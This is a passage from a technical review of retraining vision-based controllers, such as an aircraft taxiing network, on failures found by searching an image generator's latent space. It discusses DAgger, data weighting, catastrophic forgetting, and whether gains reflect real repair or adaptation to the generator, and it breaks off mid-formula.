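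Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, developed the standard method for this, DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). They start with a controller that imitates an expert's driving. They let it drive, record the states it gets into, and ask the expert for the right action in each. They add these pairs to all the data collected so far, train on everything, and repeat. They keep the version that performs best in validation.

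Their analysis explains why training on the expert's own runs is not enough. Suppose a controller picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits. It can make its first mistake at any of $T$ steps, after which it may enter a state it has never seen and go wrong at every remaining step. The expected extra cost can therefore reach $T^2\epsilon$, if one step costs at most 1. If $\epsilon$ is instead the error rate in the states the controller itself visits, the bound becomes $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards. With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the first bound is 10. The second is 0.5 if the expert needs about five steps to recover, so that $u = 5$.

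Engineers can also use $u$ to decide which images of a failed run are worth labelling. When the aircraft is 3 m from the centreline, a good steering angle still saves it, so the controller can learn from the image labelled with that angle. Once the aircraft is at the edge and pointing outwards, even the expert can't prevent the failure, and the last images before it contribute little to a controller that learns actions. Engineers should therefore look for the error that started the failure, which may have happened many steps earlier.

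Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off its track. The controller steered five times a second from a picture reduced to 25 by 19 pixels, and a person supplied the correct steering. Training on more laps driven by the person did not reduce the number of falls, because those laps were all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of about 1,000 images each, and never fell after 15. Training and testing used the same track, so the result doesn't show how well the controller would drive on others. All of the images came from the game, and the states in them came from the controller's own driving rather than a search.

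Other groups compute the labels from geometry instead of asking an expert. *Diffusion Meets DAgger* (2024) does this for robots with a camera mounted on the hand. A diffusion model takes an image from a successful demonstration and generates the view from a slightly displaced position, and a program computes the matching action. *D-CODA* (2025) extends the idea to robots with two arms. Its program converts each displaced view into target positions for the joints, discards the view if the arms cannot reach them, and merges the rest with the original data. In *Learning in ImaginationLand* (2025), the images come from a neural radiance field, a model that renders a scene from new viewpoints, and the labels come from complete collision-free paths back to the demonstration. These studies sample displaced views and do not search for failures, but their labelling method would also work for failures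 if the engineers know where the camera was.

### How much the failures should count

Let $D_{old}$ be the existing data, $D_{new}$ the labelled failures, and $\ell$ the error on one image. The retrained network minimises

$$\mathcal L(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{|D_{old}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{old}} \ell(\pi_\theta(x), y)\ +\ \lambda\,\frac{1}{|D_{new}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{new}} \ell(\pi_\theta(x), y),$$

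where $\lambda$ is the share of the total weight that the failures receive. Simply pooling the two sets, as Agarwal and Chinchali do, amounts to choosing $\lambda = |D_{new}|/(|D_{old}|+|D_{new}|)$.

Adding even a modest number of failures can change the balance of a dataset. Suppose 200 of 10,000 images, or 2%, show a runway at dusk. If the search finds 2,000 failures, all at dusk, dusk images become 2,200 of 12,000, or 18.3%. The network then trains as if dusk were about nine times as common as before. This does no harm if the network can tell dusk from day and has the capacity to handle both. But if the images are ambiguous, or the network is as small as the 32-unit network of Julian and colleagues, the extra dusk images may reduce its accuracy by day.

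Engineers can set the influence of the new images independently of their number by weighting them. If each of the 2,200 dusk images counts one eleventh as much as a daylight image, dusk again has 2% of the total weight, but the network sees eleven times as many different examples of it. Whether 2% is the right weight depends on how often the aircraft taxis at dusk and how bad a failure would be. Mixing in the failures also gives more influence to artifacts that the checks miss. If half of the 2,000 failures are false, the false ones make up 8.3% of the mixture, even if flawed images are rare in the generator's output as a whole.

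The published studies mix generated and original data in widely varying proportions. Agarwal and Chinchali added 10,000 generated scenes to 7,000 originals in their simplest task (59% generated) and 10,000 to 20,000 originals in the robot-arm task (33%). In *Learning in ImaginationLand*, fewer than 1% of the generated poses were close to the point where the robot reaches its object, so the program drew more poses within 1 cm of that point.

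Large numbers of near-identical failures are a further problem. Ross and colleagues also trained a controller for Super Mario Bros. Its early versions got stuck in front of obstacles and recorded the same situation repeatedly. When the expert took over part of the time during data collection, the average distance travelled rose slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030 out of a possible 4,200 or so. They suspect that the expert freed the character and so made the data more varied. A latent search that keeps returning to one weak spot can also fill the dataset with near-identical images. Engineers can group similar failures and limit how many they take from each group.

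### Fine-tuning or training from scratch

The simplest way to retrain is fine-tuning, in which the network starts from its existing parameters and trains for a while on the new failures. This is quick, but it can cause catastrophic forgetting, where a network loses accuracy on old data as it learns from new data. This happens because the loss on the failures doesn't penalize errors on earlier images, and the network uses the same parameters for both.

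A network with two weights shows how training only on failures can spoil estimates that were correct. Let the estimated position be $\hat p = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. A daylight image has the features $(x_1, x_2) = (1, 0)$ and a true position of 1 m, which the network estimates correctly with the learned weights $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 0$. A dusk image has the features $(1, 1)$ and a true position of 3 m, but the network estimates 1 m. Gradient descent on the dusk image alone raises both weights equally, until $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$. This corrects the dusk estimate but changes the daylight estimate from 1 m to 2 m. Training on both images together instead finds $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 2$, which gives the correct position for both.

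Training on old images alongside the new ones is called replay. Each batch mixes failures with a sample of the earlier data, so that the training loss rises if the controller becomes less accurate on that data. The sample need not be large, but a random one may contain too few images of rare conditions. If 2% of 10,000 old images show dusk, a random sample of 2,000 contains only about 40 of them, so it is better to sample each condition separately. The sample should also include failures from earlier rounds, or the controller may start failing on them again. Ma and colleagues use a different safeguard, training the controller with a penalty for departing from the actions of an earlier copy of itself.

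Training from scratch starts with random parameters and uses the old and new data together. The network doesn't see the new data last, so it doesn't overwrite old skills with new ones, although it can still perform poorly in a rare condition that has too little weight in the mixture. Training from scratch also takes more computation with every round. This hardly matters for a small taxiing network, but engineers will usually fine-tune with replay if the network took weeks to train. DAgger trains each new controller on the data from all rounds, and Agarwal and Chinchali likewise retrain on the original and generated images together, so neither method fine-tunes on failures alone.

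### What the retraining achieved

Agarwal and Chinchali tested their method on three simulated tasks. In the simplest, a robot crosses a flat area with elliptical obstacles, which it sees from above. In the second, a robot arm reaches for a blue ball among red boxes. The third is taxiing, with images of 128 by 128 pixels from X-Plane. They trained controllers in five ways:

- on the original data alone;
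- with additional ordinary data from the same or a very similar source;
- with standard augmentation, which makes random changes to the training images;
- with CURL, a method that trains a network to produce similar features for altered versions of the same image;
- with the images from their search.

Each experiment used five random seeds and test images that differed from the training data. For the obstacle tasks, the test scenes had larger obstacles. For taxiing, the controller was trained on afternoon images and tested on images of the runway at night. The table gives the method's improvement over standard augmentation.

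| Task | Test images | Control cost | Waypoint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat area with obstacles | Larger obstacles | 33.6% | 66.1% |
| | From the search | 49.9% | 51.5% |
| Robot arm | Larger obstacles | 29.1% | 37.1% |
| | From the search | 36.2% | 32.8% |
| Taxiing | Night | 36.2% | 89.2% |
| | From the search | 41.7% | 69.1% |

The rows marked "from the search" show that the controllers improved on the kind of image they had trained on, but this would happen even if they had only fitted the generator, so the evidence for repair is in the other rows. In those rows, waypoint error is more informative than control cost, because it compares the predictions with the correct waypoints, while a wrong waypoint can have a low control cost.

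Retraining on the generated failures helped when conditions changed, but not on ordinary test images. On those, control cost was about the same as with training on the original data alone and slightly worse than with the other three methods. CURL did best on ordinary images but no better than standard augmentation on unfamiliar ones.

Agarwal and Chinchali's earlier version of the paper, *Task-Driven Data Augmentation for Vision-Based Robotic Control* (2022), also reports collisions for the flat area. Among 2,200 scenes with larger and closer obstacles, the controller trained on the original data collided in 585, the one trained with more ordinary data in 552, the one trained with standard augmentation in 489, and the one retrained on generated scenes in 422. This is a real improvement, but the retrained controller still collided in 19% of scenes. On the original test scenes, the four controllers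 had 389, 314, 321 and 334 collisions, respectively.

Collisions fell from 489 to 422, a reduction of 14%, but Agarwal and Chinchali report 15.8% because they divide by the smaller number. If the control costs in the table follow the same convention, an improvement of 33.6% means the cost fell by about 25%. The estimates also changed a good deal between versions of the paper, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. In the earlier version, the improvement in control cost at night was 28.2%, and the improvement in waypoint error with larger obstacles was only 4.5%, compared with 66.1% in the published version.

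The comparison with standard augmentation may also overstate the method's advantage in the taxiing task. Agarwal and Chinchali describe the augmentation in one place as random changes of contrast, brightness and blur, and in another as random crops, rotations and changes of hue. A crop moves the runway within the picture and a rotation tilts it, so the network would learn a wrong position from an image that kept its old label after either change. If the augmented taxiing images included such cases, part of the method's advantage at night comes from labelling errors in the data used for the comparison. The amounts of added data also differed, which makes it harder to tell whether targeted failures work better than the same amount of ordinary data.

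The taxiing results come from a fixed set of images. The controller predicted a waypoint for each image and the MPC computed the cost of following it, but the aircraft's steering never affected the next image. The results therefore show better perception and planning at night, but they don't establish that the aircraft would stay on the runway in a closed loop.

### The night images in the generator's training data

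The main weakness of the taxiing experiment is that the generator's training data included night images. Agarwal and Chinchali acknowledge that they trained the taxiing VAE on all the weather conditions in the X-Plane collection so that it could produce night scenes. The test used different images, but they showed the same runway at night. Agarwal and Chinchali call the test images "real X-Plane night images", which means that the simulator rendered them rather than the VAE, not that a camera took them.

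Starting from afternoon images, the search found that the controller performed worse in darkness, and the retrained controller then did better in the dark. On a two-dimensional map of the images' codes, the generated images lie close to the night images, while the images from standard augmentation lie far from them. Agarwal and Chinchali attribute the improvement to this closeness, and they are probably right. But the generated images may lie close to the night images because the VAE had learned to reproduce night images.

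The experiment still supports the narrower claim that the method can help when some recordings lack labels. A VAE trains on unlabelled images, so an operator with labelled afternoon recordings and unlabelled night ones could use the method to give the controller labelled night images. If the aircraft's position in the night recordings were known, as it is in the X-Plane collection, the operator could train the controller on them directly. The experiment doesn't show that searching latent codes prepares a controller for conditions nobody has recorded. To test that, the researchers would have had to withhold the night images from the generator too.

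It is also unclear whether the initial perception network had no prior training on night images, as the test requires. Agarwal and Chinchali write that neither the initial perception network nor the initial planning network had ever received a night image, but also that the perception network is the encoder half of the VAE, which they retrained after the search. A VAE's encoder and decoder train together, so night images had already shaped the perception network if it started from the encoder's parameters, but not if it started afresh on afternoon images. Either way, only the controller retrained on the search's results learned from images that the decoder had produced.

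Agarwal and Chinchali give conflicting accounts of the VAE training data for the two obstacle tasks. In describing the experiments, they write that they trained a VAE for each of the three tasks "on all the datasets", which would include the scenes with larger obstacles. In discussing limitations, they write that they used all the datasets only for taxiing. If the second statement is correct, the gains of 33.6% and 29.1% in the obstacle tasks are better evidence of repair than the larger gain at night, because neither the generator nor the controller had trained on the larger obstacles.

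## Repair or adaptation to the generator

A controller that stops failing on generated images after retraining may have learned to interpret a dark runway correctly, or it may have learned to recognise the generator's images and treat them differently. Failures on generated images would drop equally in either case, so the drop alone is not evidence of repair.

### Why the same training can go either way

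Image generators leave traces in their output, such as a faint repeating texture, slightly soft edges or missing fine detail. People rarely notice these traces, but a neural network can use them like any other feature. If every failure in the training data comes from the generator and every ordinary image comes from the camera, the traces appear in exactly the images where the network's estimate was wrong before retraining. The network can then lower its training error by changing its estimate whenever it detects the traces.

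A network with three weights shows how much of a correction can go astray in this way. Let the estimated position be $\hat p = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + w_3 x_3$. The feature $x_1$ is 1 in every image, $x_2$ is 1 at dusk and 0 by day, and $x_3$ is the strength of the generator's trace, which is 0 in camera images. The aircraft is 1 m from the centreline in a daylight image and 3 m from it in a dusk image. The weights start at $(1, 0, 0)$, so the network estimates 1 m for both. The training data consist of the daylight image from the camera and a generated dusk image with a trace of strength $\tau$. Gradient descent fits both images exactly and ends at

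$$w_1 = 1, \qquad w_2 = \frac{2}{1+\tau^2}, \qquad w_3 = \frac{2\tau}{1+\tau^2}.$$

A camera image taken at dusk has no trace, so the retrained network estimates $1 + 2/(1+\tau^2)$ metres for it. If the generated image has no trace either ($\tau = 0$), the estimate is the correct 3 m, and retraining has repaired the network. The estimate falls to 2 m at $\tau = 1$ and to 1.2 m at $\tau = 3$. At $\tau = 3$, the network makes no error on the generated image, but its estimate for the real one is still 1.8 m too low.

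The same arithmetic shows why retraining can work. The weight $w_2$ applies to every dusk image, so any part of the correction that goes into $w_2$ improves the estimate for all of them. A failure found by the search is useful for retraining if the network misreads something in it that real cameras also record, such as a shadow or worn paint.

It also suggests an easy precaution. Engineers can weaken the trace as a cue by adding generated images that the controller already handles, as well as the failures. Suppose they add a generated daylight image with its correct label of 1 m. The trace now also appears in an image where the old estimate was right, so it no longer predicts an error. Training drives $w_3$ to 0 and $w_2$ to 2, and the estimate for a real dusk image becomes 3 m. A deep network could still learn to respond to the combination of dusk and trace, so this doesn't guarantee a repair.

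Wrong labels can also make a network seem repaired when it isn't. A network that has learned the generator's position errors scores perfectly on generated images because it makes the same errors, but its estimates on real images get worse.

Finally, a small network may become less accurate on real camera images if many of the added failures are artifacts of the image generator. The network has few weights with which to fit all its training images, and retraining would adjust them to fit patterns that no camera produces.

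### Counting failures in matched conditions

Engineers can tell repair from adaptation by testing the controller under the same conditions with generated images and with independently rendered ones. A condition is a starting state and a setting, such as 2 m left of the centreline at dusk. In an invented example, the old controller fails in 60 of 200 conditions with generated images, and in 36 of those 60 it also fails with rendered images. The retrained controller still fails in 6 of the 60 with generated images and in 30 of the 36 with rendered ones.

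| Images | Failures before | Failures after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 60 | 6 | −90% |
| Independently rendered | 36 | 30 | −17% |

An engineer who saw only the first row would conclude that retraining had nearly solved the problem. All the proofs that Ma and colleagues compute for their controllers belong in that row.

The table also implies that the generator has become less useful for finding failures. The controller still fails in 30 of the rendered conditions, but it can still fail on generated images in at most 6 of those. In at least 24 conditions, the real weakness remains but the generator no longer reveals it. Another search near the same latent codes would probably miss those 24, so the engineers would seem to have more reason to trust the controller even though it is hardly any safer.

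Even the drop from 36 to 30 may overstate the gain. The 36 conditions were chosen because the old controller failed in them. Retraining the same network on the original data with a different random seed would make it fail in slightly different conditions, so some of the 36 would pass by luck. Engineers should therefore rerun all 200 conditions with rendered images, because six new failures in conditions where the old controller succeeded would leave the total unchanged.

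### Evidence from image classification

Researchers in image classification have trained networks in the latent space of a generative model since at least 2018. They usually test on both ordinary and generated images, but their results are for single images with class labels.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, encode each training image $x_n$ as a latent code $z_n$, look for a small change $\zeta$ to the code that makes the classifier $f$ err, and train on the decoded result:

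$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{n}\ \max_{\lVert\zeta\rVert_\infty \le \eta}\ \mathcal L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z_n + \zeta);\, w),\ y_n\big).$$

The inner maximisation is a search for failures, and the outer minimisation is retraining. Unlike in the retraining cycle for controllers, the search starts again at every training step, against the current network. Half of each batch was unaltered images.

Stutz and colleagues tried the method on four kinds of image. The first was a synthetic set of letters from 1,000 fonts, which a formula shifts, shears, scales and rotates, so the exact generator is known. The others were handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and photographs of faces. For these, they trained a separate generator for each class. On the letters, the method considerably lowered the error on ordinary test images, especially with few training images, and a learned generator worked nearly as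 well as the exact one. The benefit was smaller but clear on digits and mostly disappeared on clothing. It also shrank on faces, where most of the images from the search looked unrealistic. The improvement on clothing came back when they replaced the learned generator with hard-to-classify shifts, rotations and similar transformations, so the problem was the generator rather than the search.

Three further experiments in the same paper bear on the causes of failure:

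- A single generator for all classes let the search turn one digit into another while keeping the old label. Although the permitted change to the code was only a third as large, training on these images gave slightly worse results than ordinary training.
- Changing the latent codes at random, instead of searching for errors, did not help.
- Training on images with pixel noise chosen to fool the classifier required roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many training images to reach the same accuracy. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the noise patterns, which the network has to learn in addition to the task.

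Some of the gain with few training images may come from additional images used to train the generators. The classifiers trained on as few as 250 images, but the paper describes one generator per class, not one for each size of training set, so the generators had probably trained on many more images than the smallest classifiers. Night recordings reached Agarwal and Chinchali's controller in a similar way, through their VAE.

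Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, give the figures that separate the effects most clearly. They train a VAE on pairs of images, each an image and an altered version of it, so that a latent code represents an alteration such as fog or a different lamp. One experiment uses small colour photographs with 12 computed corruptions, including blur, bad weather and pixelation, and holds out three more for testing. In the other, the network labels the material at every pixel in a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lightings. They compare training on the original altered images, on images from random latent codes, and on images from the worst codes a search can find. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

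| Training images | Corruptions: worst generated | Corruptions: same 12 types | Corruptions: held out | Lighting: worst generated | Lighting: photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original altered images | 17.8 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 27.1 | 45.2 |
| Random codes | 43.4 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 24.7 | 41.5 |
| Worst codes | 55.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 35.4 | 41.7 |

Compared with drawing codes at random, searching for the worst ones raised accuracy on images from the generator by 12.2 percentage points for corruptions and 10.7 for lighting. It changed accuracy on other images by only −0.2 to +0.3 points, so almost all of the gain from searching was adaptation to the generator.

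The generator itself helped with corruptions. Training on images generated from random codes gave 89.6% on the held-out types, against 85.0% for training on the corrupted images directly, possibly because the VAE adds variety by blending corruptions. For lighting, training on the photographs gave the best result on photographs but did much worse than the search on generated images. Someone who chose between the methods by their failures on generated images would therefore have picked the worse network for real scenes.

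Wong and Kolter also measured coverage, the distance from each real altered image to the nearest image the VAE can produce. This distance averaged 0.005 for corruptions and 0.006 for lighting. The two datasets differ too much for an exact comparison, but good coverage evidently didn't ensure that the generated images were better for training than the real ones.

*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) makes a stronger case for repair. It uses a network that learns, without labels, to translate images from one condition to another. In one experiment, the network learned to turn clear pictures of street signs into mildly degraded ones, at level 2 on a severity scale of 0 to 5. The researchers then trained a classifier on labelled clear images and their generated versions, and tested it at levels 3 to 5, which neither network had trained on. The comparison classifier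 had the advantage of labelled level 2 images. At level 5, the classifier trained with the generator still reached 70.7% accuracy in snow, against 60.9% for the comparison. The figures were 70.1% and 47.5% in haze, 74.8% and 66.9% in rain, and 89.4% and 78.8% with faded colours. Adaptation to mildly degraded images would not by itself explain these gains at higher severity.

These gains are little evidence that searching for failures helps, however. The algorithm draws ten sets of random codes for each batch and keeps the set with the highest total error. In a batch of, say, 64 images, hard and easy codes largely average out, so the worst of ten sets is only about a fifth of a standard deviation harder per image than a random one. The study's experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, used random codes with no search. The generator learned a condition from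 ten classes, and the classifier trained on fifty others. Accuracy rose from 26.9 to 53.0% for altered brightness, from 16.3 to 36.0% for frost and from 8.7 to 24.6% for fog. Another augmentation method, AugMix, did better in fog, at 29.1%. Its accuracy for snow, contrast and brightness was around 1% or lower, which is worse than guessing among fifty classes, so a fault in the training run probably explains those results.

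Random codes thus did not help Stutz and colleagues but greatly helped Robey and colleagues, probably because the first generator produced small variations on images already in the classifier's training data, while the second added snow and fog that were missing from it. If the same holds for vehicles, an image generator that can produce a condition missing from the controller's training data will help however engineers choose the codes. Searching for codes should matter more when the controller has trained on the condition but still misreads rare cases of it.

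Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, replaced every ImageNet training image with a generated one of the same class and tested the resulting classifier on real photographs. Training on real images gave 73.1% accuracy, compared with 42.7% for images from BigGAN-deep, then one of the best GANs, and 54.8% for images from VQ-VAE-2, a type of VAE. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep images recognised no real photographs from four classes, including balloons and spatulas. Yet BigGAN-deep had scored far better than VQ-VAE-2 on a standard measure of realism and variety, so such scores are a poor guide to which generator to train with.

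They also added generated images to the real ones, which is closer to how engineers retrain a controller. At best, this raised how often the right class was among the classifier's top five guesses by about 0.2 percentage points, and most additions lowered it. The images that helped came from latent codes kept close to the average, which produce convincing but similar pictures. When such pictures replaced the real data entirely, accuracy fell as low as 5.1%. Coverage therefore matters most when generated images replace the real data, and validity matters most when they supplement it.

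Generators have improved greatly since 2019. *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023) repeated the replacement test with a fine-tuned text-to-image diffusion model and reported 69.2% accuracy on real photographs for the same type of classifier. Generated images also made better training data than real ones in more classes than before. The 2019 figures therefore underestimate the quality of training data from current generators, at least for everyday objects, since these models are trained on many examples of them.

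### From single images to a closed loop

The causes of adaptation to the generator apply directly to a perception network like TaxiNet because, like a classifier, it trains on single labelled images. The sizes of the effects in classifiers do not carry over.

Small image changes are more likely to make a label wrong for a vehicle controller than for a digit classifier. A picture of a 7 remains a 7 under most small changes, and Stutz and colleagues protected the label further by using one generator per class. The nearest equivalent for an aircraft is a generator that takes the aircraft's state as an input, but positions have no clear boundaries between them. Moving the centreline by a few pixels changes the correct answer, so the damage that Stutz and colleagues saw only when one digit turned into another can begin with changes nobody would notice.

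Average accuracy is also a poor predictor of how the aircraft behaves in closed loop. Two retrained networks can both estimate heading correctly and have the same root-mean-square position error, 1 m, on any set of photographs. If the first is always 1 m out in the same direction, the aircraft settles 1 m from the centreline. If the second network's errors are independent from one image to the next, and the steering rule given earlier for the taxiing aircraft works in degrees, the aircraft's distance from the centreline has a standard deviation of only about 0.3 m.

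A gain of 0.3 percentage points, like the one on held-out corruptions, could therefore remove most of a vehicle's failures or none of them, depending on whether the corrected errors were the ones that recur along a run. Because retraining also changes the vehicle's path, and with it the images the vehicle receives, replaying the images from an old failure doesn't show whether the new controller would avoid it. The counts in a table of matched conditions have to come from new closed-loop runs.

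### Controls that isolate the cause

If generated failures fall much more than rendered ones, retraining has fitted the controller to the generator, but the engineers still don't know how. The simplest way to find out whether the generator's visual traces are the cause is a round trip, in which the engineers use the generator to reconstruct ordinary camera images. The scene stays the same and only the way it is drawn changes. With a VAE, they encode the image and then decode it. Many GANs have no encoder, but the engineers can fix the state and search for the latent code whose image comes closest to the recorded one, which is how Wong and Kolter measure coverage.

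They first run the old controller on the round-tripped images. If it fails on these but not on the originals, the traces alone can cause failures. They then train a copy of the old controller on round-tripped ordinary images with the original labels and count its failures on generated images. In the invented example above, suppose this copy reduces failures on generated images from 60 to 25. Then familiarity with the generator's drawing style would be enough to remove about 35 of the 54 failures that retraining removed.

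Ravuri and Vinyals encoded and decoded the whole ImageNet training set with VQ-VAE-2. The reconstructions looked almost identical to the originals. A classifier trained on them reached 69.9% accuracy on real photographs, compared with 73.1% when trained on the originals and 54.8% when trained on newly generated images. Reconstruction therefore accounted for 3.2 of the 18.3 points lost with generated images, and the other 15.1 came from the content the model produced without a photograph to copy. In this case, the traces left by the generator reduced accuracy less than the content of the images did, although the balance might differ for a small generator with coarser output.

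Engineers can also use the round trip to explain why the retrained controller passes some conditions when they are generated but fails them when they are rendered. They can send the rendered images through the generator and run the retrained controller on the results. If the controller now succeeds, it probably relies on the trace. The generator might instead have smoothed away the shadow that caused the failure, which engineers can check by running the old controller on the same images. If the old controller still fails, smoothing does not explain the retrained controller's success. The round trip can underestimate the effect of the traces, because ordinary images have ordinary latent codes, while failures often lie near the edge of the latent space, where the traces may be stronger.

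Another check is to train a simple classifier to tell generated images from camera images of the same states, using only the activity of the controller's last hidden layer. An accuracy of 50% means that the classifier found no usable information about the source in that layer. If accuracy rises from 60% before retraining to 95% afterwards, retraining has made the layer encode the source more clearly. The weather must match as well as the states, since otherwise the classifier may only detect that the generated images are darker. High accuracy also doesn't prove that the controller uses the information. To test this, engineers can remove the component of the activity that separates the two sources and see whether steering gets worse on generated images but stays the same on camera images.

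The remaining control replaces the failures with images from random latent codes, keeping the generator, labelling rule and number of images the same. It separates the benefit of the search from that of the generator, as Wong and Kolter did by comparing random and worst codes. Agarwal and Chinchali did not compare their method with random codes from their VAE. Such codes would also have produced night scenes, so the controller's improvement at night may come mostly from the VAE rather than the search.

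## Whether targeted failures beat the same amount of ordinary data

A controller often improves with any additional training data, and searching for failures takes extra work. To find out whether the search was worth it, engineers need to compare a controller retrained on failures with one retrained on the same number of new, ordinary images, using the same network and training time.

Let $\theta$ be the original controller, $\theta_O$ the one retrained with $n$ ordinary new images, and $\theta_F$ the one retrained with $n$ failures. The total improvement from retraining on failures then splits into two parts:

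$$R_h(\theta) - R_h(\theta_F) = \big[R_h(\theta) - R_h(\theta_O)\big] + \big[R_h(\theta_O) - R_h(\theta_F)\big].$$

The first bracket is the benefit of more data and more training, and the second is the benefit of targeting. The second can be negative while the total is positive, so a before-and-after comparison can make targeting look useful even when the same amount of ordinary data would have worked better. Agarwal and Chinchali included a controller trained with additional ordinary data, but the amounts of added ordinary and targeted data differed.

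Failures can take much more effort to produce than the same number of ordinary images. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) pasted pictures of cars onto photographs of roads and varied 14 settings, such as brightness and the cars' positions, to find images that a car detector got wrong. Random sampling found 103 failures in 10,000 images, or about one in 97. Their program labels every image automatically, so finding 750 failures by random sampling would take about as much effort as producing 73,000 labelled ordinary images. If people have to label the images, comparing equal numbers is fairer.

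### TaxiNet trained on new data

Fremont and colleagues made the comparison in a closed loop, although they searched simulator settings rather than latent codes. They tested each version of TaxiNet in about 4,000 simulated 30-second runs, varying the time of day, cloud, rain and starting position. Because the aircraft started up to 8 m from the centreline, they relaxed Boeing's requirement to coming within 1.5 m of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and staying there.

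They then trained three new networks from scratch, using as many images as for the original and the same training settings.

| Training images | Runs meeting the requirement | Runs leaving the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New varied set, sampled at random | 82% | 3.9% |
| New varied set, evenly spread | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set with weak spots over-represented | 86% | 0.5% |

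About 27 of the 31 percentage points of improvement came from training on the kind of conditions that the tests contained, not from the failures. Fremont and colleagues drew the new varied set from the same description of conditions that they used for the tests, and they had written that description before the search began.

For the third network, they chose the settings with a Halton sequence, which spreads samples with few gaps or clusters. This network met the requirement about as often as the second but left the runway in roughly 24 runs instead of 156.

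Only the fourth network's training data was chosen using test results. The third network still did badly where another runway crosses, about 1,450 m along, and had difficulty at the start of the runway. Fremont and colleagues therefore raised the share of images from 1,200 to 1,600 m from 20% to 50%, and the share from the first 400 m from 20% to 35%. Since the set stayed the same size, the rest of the runway had a quarter as many images as before. The fourth network did markedly better near the intersection, though it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there, and it did worse on the rest of the runway. Overall, it scored 3 points higher than the network trained on the evenly spread set.

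With 4,000 runs, the standard error is about 0.6 points for a success rate near 82% and about 0.8 points for the difference between two such rates. Random variation in the test runs is therefore unlikely to explain the 3-point difference, although it could explain the 1-point difference between 82 and 83%. But two networks trained on the same images can also perform differently, and Fremont and colleagues do not report by how much, so it is unclear whether 3 points is a large difference.

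### TaxiNet trained further with added data

A second experiment was closer to the retraining cycle, in which engineers keep the old data and add to it. Fremont and colleagues took the 82% network, enlarged its training and validation sets by 20%, and trained it for 20 more epochs, or passes through the data. They tried three kinds of additional image:

- With ordinary images from the varied set's conditions, the network met the requirement in 85% of runs.
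- With images from conditions in which the search had found many failures, it met the requirement in 82%.
- With images from the runway intersection, it met the requirement in 73%.

More data and training gained 3 points. Replacing the ordinary images with failures erased that gain, and replacing them with intersection images lost 12 points.

Most of the loss of accuracy probably occurred away from the intersection. Only about a tenth of test runs start on the stretch where the additional images came from, and the network was already doing badly there, so failures at the intersection can hardly account for a fall from 82 to 73%. Catastrophic forgetting in its usual form doesn't explain the fall, because all the old images were still in the training set.

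Nor were there too many intersection images in the mixture. That stretch, from 1,350 to 1,550 m, covers a tenth of the runway and so supplied about 10% of the varied set. Adding 20% more images, all from the same stretch, raises its share to

$$\frac{10 + 20}{120} = 25\%.$$

The set that over-represented weak spots took 50% of its images from a 400 m range. The same stretch is half of that range, so it also supplied 25% of the images in this set. Of the two networks trained with this share, one met the requirement in 86% of runs and the other in 73%.

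Fremont and colleagues don't explain the difference, but their two procedures differed in other ways. The 86% network started from random parameters and had more images from the start of the runway. It kept the varied set's validation images, whereas the 73% network had intersection images in its validation set too. If training used that set to choose which version of the network to keep, it would have favoured versions that did well at the intersection, even if they did worse on the rest of the runway. The 73% result could also have come from an unlucky training run.

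The intersection images may be hard to learn from as well. The crossing runway hides the centreline and the edge markings, so training can push the network's estimate towards an average position, as it can with images that are too dark. That change can then spread to similar images. This would affect both networks, however, so it can't explain the gap between them on its own.

### Why a high failure rate is a poor guide

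A simple model of the runway shows what engineers would need to know to target well. Divide it into stretches, let $q_i$ be the share of test runs on stretch $i$, and let $s_i(n_i)$ be the success rate there when the training set contains $n_i$ images of it. The overall success rate is

$$S = \sum_i q_i\, s_i(n_i).$$

If the total number of images is fixed, moving a few from stretch $j$ to stretch $i$ raises $S$ only when

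$$q_i\, s_i'(n_i) > q_j\, s_j'(n_j),$$

where $s_i'$ is the gain in success rate per additional image. The failure rate $1 - s_i$ does not appear in this condition. A stretch may have a high failure rate because the training set contains few images of it, in which case more will help. It may also have a high failure rate because the markings are invisible, and then $s_i'$ is close to zero however many images the engineers add.

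The stretches aren't independent, although the model treats them that way. Training on an image from one part of the runway usually helps on other parts too, though an image of an unusual place may worsen performance elsewhere. Engineers can roughly measure $s_i'$ by adding a small batch of failures of one kind, retraining, and checking whether such failures become rarer on images outside the batch.

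### Failures that differ from one another

A search for only the worst failures tends to return many versions of the same one. In *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) tested whether more varied failures improve retraining. They retrained a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel of an image to a class such as road or car, and tested it on real photographs but not in a closed loop.

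DESIGNATE, the method of Attaoui and colleagues, searches positions and directions of a car in the driving simulator AirSim. For each position, AirSim outputs a map of each pixel's class. A GAN turns the map into a realistic street image, and the map serves as the label for that image. The GAN was trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs mainly from Germany. The segmentation network had learned from the same collection, so the GAN did not give it access to photographs of new places, whereas the VAE in Agarwal and Chinchali's taxiing experiment did provide access to night scenes.

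The search is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates. It runs for 100 generations of 12 images and favours images with two properties. The first is that the network finds the cars badly, measured by the overlap

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN},$$

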